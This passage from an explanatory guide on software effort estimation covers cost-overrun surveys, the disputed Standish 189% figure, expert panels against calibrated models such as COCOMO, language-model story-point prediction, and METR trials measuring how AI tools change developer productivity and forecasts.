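| Norwegian survey | 76% | 41% | 62% | 25% |

The Norwegian survey used the signed balanced error, which gives early finishes more weight than the ordinary percentage does, so the measure doesn't exaggerate the 41%.

Projects for public clients overran by 67% on average, compared with 21% for private clients. Moløkken-Østvold attributes the gap to political, organisational and individual differences between the two kinds of client. Projects that used flexible development methods, such as agile, also had smaller overruns. These projects were no smaller than the others and delivered about the same share of the planned functions, so he suggests that closer contact with the client helped. With 52 projects, though, other differences between the groups could explain either result.

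Managers in the survey tended to believe that their company estimated more accurately than it did. The researchers also saw little change in accuracy over the previous 10 to 20 years.

These averages describe the industry as it was more than 20 years ago, and even then individual projects varied widely. In the later IT records that Flyvbjerg and colleagues analysed, only 40% of projects overran, but a few extreme cases pushed the average overrun to 80%. A manager who plans for a typical overrun of 30% or 40% may therefore overestimate the cost of most projects and greatly underestimate the cost of a few.

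### The Standish Group's figures

Many people know a much larger figure, an average cost overrun of 189%. It is commonly quoted from the first CHAOS report on IT projects, published in 1994 by the Standish Group, an American research firm. The report was free to download, and its results appeared in government reports and research papers.

In a paper included in Moløkken-Østvold's thesis, he and Jørgensen argue that the 189% figure is probably far too high. Average overruns in other surveys of the period ranged from 18% to about 40%. They also point out that the firm didn't explain in its report how it chose its projects or what it meant by "cost overrun".

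The Standish figure of 189% could mean that projects cost 189% of their estimates, an overrun of 89%, or that they overran by 189% and cost almost three times their estimates. Moløkken-Østvold's review of surveys gives the Standish overrun as 89%.

The figure also applies only to "challenged" projects, meaning those that ran late, went over budget or lacked some of the specified functions. Leaving out the successful projects raises the average. Suppose five projects in ten finish on budget and the other five overrun by 80%. The average overrun is 40% for all ten but 80% for the five that overran.

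These two points could bring the Standish figure much closer to the others, but nobody outside the firm could check them. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen advised people to stop relying on the 189% figure until the Standish Group disclosed its method.

### Patterns in individual tasks

Task records, unlike project surveys, can show whether the same people keep making the same mistakes. Shape of Code measured how consistently the 47 developers on the 13,669-task project estimated too high or too low. It fitted a separate correction factor for each person and each type of work, such as design, coding or testing.

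A manager can use arithmetic to correct a developer's consistent estimating errors. If the developer's testing tasks usually take 1.3 times the estimate and coding tasks 0.9 times, the manager can multiply new estimates by those factors. Waiting for the developer to improve is less promising, since Shape of Code found no gain in accuracy with practice.

Across most projects in the public task records, the blog found the same relation between estimates and results:

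actual = *K* × estimate^0.9

*K* varies by project. If *K* is 1.5 and the times are in minutes, a task estimated at 15 minutes takes about 17, while one estimated at eight hours takes about six and a half. Developers thus underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. Some of this pattern would appear even if the errors were random, because the tasks with the lowest estimates include many that somebody underestimated by chance.

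The relation often explains only about half of the variation in actual times. Nearly all of these tasks took a few hours at most, and the same person usually estimated the task and did it, so the pattern may not hold for a panel's estimate of a whole project. The 679,904 task records released in 2026 would allow a larger test.

Companies' estimates for the same system vary far more than differences in how developers write programs can explain. When researchers asked 14 companies to bid for one system, the longest estimated schedule was ten times the shortest. Some variation is legitimate because different people would build different programs, but when several programmers write software to the same specification, the standard deviation of the programs' lengths is only about 25% of the average.

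### Experts against formal models

Jørgensen found 15 studies that compared expert estimates with estimates from models. The experts were more accurate in five, the models were more accurate in five, and the other five found no difference.

Despite the even split, the results depended heavily on whether the researchers had calibrated the model by adjusting its constants to the organisation's own past projects. If a model predicts 100 days for projects that usually take a company 150, calibration multiplies its estimates by 1.5.

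| Type of study | Experts better | No difference | Models better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with uncalibrated models | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments with calibrated models | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Surveys and records of working organisations | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Other studies | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The experiments mostly measured whether the human estimators or the models had better information. In the experiments with uncalibrated models, the experts knew things about software work that the models' constants didn't reflect. The human estimators were at a disadvantage in the four experiments with calibrated models. Three of these used students, and the fourth gave professionals project data in a format designed for models instead of the specification they would normally read.

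The studies of working organisations are more realistic but harder to interpret. In one, five projects that used a model based on function points, a measure of how much the software does for its users, had more accurate estimates than 21 projects that relied on experts. But most of the five had also made an expert estimate and combined the two. In another study, of 140 changes to an existing system, the model that outperformed the experts was built from all the data, including later tasks, while the experts knew only about earlier ones. The experts' estimates could also influence how long the work took, but the model's were calculated too late to do so.

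The models' clearest advantage was in avoiding large overruns. In a survey of 597 Dutch companies, those that used function points were no more accurate than the others on small and medium projects and less accurate on large ones, but fewer of their projects took more than double the estimate.

Software experts estimate about as well as models do, which is unusual. In about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with statistical models, the models did at least as well every time. Jørgensen thinks software experts compare well partly because the software models are weak. An analysis of 12 sets of project data, for example, found no dependable relation between a program's size and the effort it took. Experts also know things that no model includes, such as which programmer tends to polish a feature beyond what the customer asked for.

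Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik report that a later review, by Jørgensen in 2007, again found that models were on average no more accurate than expert judgement. They add that in other kinds of forecasting, judgement did better than models in unstable conditions but worse in stable ones.

### The case for models

Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, object to the idea that experts are always the better choice. They point out that NASA and the aerospace industry use formal models widely, and they give several reasons for doing so:

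- Experts often generalise from their first few projects and rarely revise their beliefs afterwards.
- A model gives an answer in seconds, whereas Valerdi's three sessions with 40 experts took 48 working days of their time.
- An analyst can run a model many times with slightly different inputs to see how uncertain the result is.
- Planning poker suits small tasks, but a large project needs a budget before anyone has divided it into tasks, and that budget is hard to change later.

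They also compared newer methods with the 2000 version of COCOMO, which uses the program's size and 22 ratings of the product, the staff and the working conditions. On four sets of project data, none of the newer methods predicted effort better. Estimates based on size alone were less accurate than those that also used the ratings, which may partly explain why the basic version of COCOMO did so badly in Hari and colleagues' test.

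Their experiment compared models only with other models, so it doesn't show that COCOMO is more accurate than a panel. All the data were in COCOMO's format, and Boehm, who created COCOMO, was one of the researchers. Most of COCOMO's inputs are opinions, such as judgements of how capable the programmers are or how complex the product is. A COCOMO estimate therefore contains a good deal of expert judgement, though the experts don't estimate the hours directly.

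Such models need an early estimate of software size. Mathew, Menzies and Hihn (2016), in *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation*, found that these estimates are often wrong by up to 100%, but that errors this large didn't significantly increase the error in the effort estimate.

This result is surprising because size has a strong effect in the formula:

effort = 2.94 × (product of the multipliers) × size^*b*

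Size is measured in thousands of lines of code. With average ratings, *b* is about 1.1, so doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.1. Very weak analysts alone add 42% to the effort, and the formula has 17 such multipliers. Mathew and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about everything else matters more than uncertainty about size. That supports the models as a group, but they will still greatly underestimate the effort for a project that turns out to be twice as large as expected.

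Neither supporters of expert panels nor supporters of models have shown that a company should give up the other method. A calibrated model's errors differ from a panel's, and the model costs little to run, so a company can use it as an independent check on the panel's total, just as it can use a comparison with a finished project.

### Language models as estimators

Researchers have also tried to automate planning poker. In *Agile Story-Point Estimation*, a program finds the earlier tasks in a project that are most similar to a new one. It passes them to a small language model (Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters), which predicts the new task's story points.

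The researchers tested the program on 23 open-source projects. They used the oldest 80% of each project's tasks as examples and the newest 20% as the test, so the examples never included future tasks. The program outperformed older machine-learning methods in several comparisons. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly between small and large projects or between the two search methods they tried.

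The program was scored on how closely it matched the story points each team had chosen, not the hours the work took. If a team always underestimated its testing tasks, a program with a perfect score would underestimate them too. The experiment therefore can't show whether a language model forecasts effort better than people do.

Research on this subject also needs careful checking. An earlier study used the language model GPT-2 to predict story points, but other researchers found a programming error that made its results unreliable.

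The program's search for old tasks may be more useful to a panel than its prediction. Estimators can see the old tasks behind each number and look up how long they took. The moderator should not show the program's number until everyone has written down a first estimate, since seeing it earlier could pull their estimates toward it.

### Forecasts of work done with AI tools

Language models have affected estimation mainly by changing the work being estimated. Developers now have to predict how long a task will take with an AI assistant, and early evidence suggests people have judged this poorly.

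*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task.

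| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Suppose a manager has a sound estimate of 100 hours for work without AI, and cuts it to 76 because the developers expect AI to save 24%. If the work takes 119 hours, it overruns the new estimate by 57%. The developers in the trial still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, so using the tools hadn't corrected their expectations.

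But the developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks were large. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Correlation doesn't change if someone multiplies every forecast by the same number, so it measures whether people get the relative sizes right. The AI tools didn't make that harder. The developers mainly misjudged the tools' overall effect.

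AI may also have changed the work. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.16). They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output, and a task list written before these tools existed would leave out this work.

The slowdown itself is a poor guide to current tools. These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, most used AI models from early 2025, and the plausible increase in time ranged from 2% to 39%. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported in February 2026 that AI cut the time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new ones (METR, 2026). Both results are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

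METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part.

People's own reports are much more favourable. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Asked about the value of their work, respondents typically said AI multiplied it by only 1.4 to 2. People with AI take on quick extra jobs, such as a chart or a dashboard, that they would otherwise have skipped. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew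 about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

A manager shouldn't divide a project estimate by three. Even if AI triples the speed of coding, a 100-day project with 40 days of coding still takes 60 + 40/3 ≈ 73 days if the other work takes as long as before.

### Whether past effort data still help

Old records can stay useful for a long time. Menzies and colleagues applied COCOMO constants from late-1990s projects, unchanged, to projects from 1970 to 2010, and the constants still worked well.

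AI tools change much faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, people used one of two Anthropic models to make the same program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The study covered only one task, of a kind that suits AI well, but it suggests that changing models can make a team's records out of date within months.

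Past tasks still help a team judge relative size, as the correlations in METR's first trial suggest, but the team needs to update its ratio of actual to estimated effort more often. Suppose the library's supplier used to take 1.3 times its estimated hours, but its last 20 tasks with its current AI tools took 0.9 times the estimate. The panel's 740 hours would become 962 with the old ratio and 666 with the new one, before any allowance for forgotten tasks.

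The manager shouldn't subtract a further saving for AI. The developers presumably had the tools in mind when they estimated those 20 tasks, so the new ratio already includes both the tools' effect and any error in how much the developers expected them to help. The panel presumably has AI tools in mind too, so the moderator should write down which tools the panel assumed.

The team also has to decide what counts as effort. Some developers in METR's second trial struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. For a cost estimate, the simplest rule is to log the hours a person spends instructing the agent and checking and correcting its output, and to record the cost of the AI separately.

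A team that wants to know how much time its AI tools save can run a small version of METR's trial. The manager picks a few dozen short tasks, the developers write down their forecasts, and a coin flip determines which tasks they do without AI. The manager chooses the tasks so that developers don't leave out those they would hate to do without AI.
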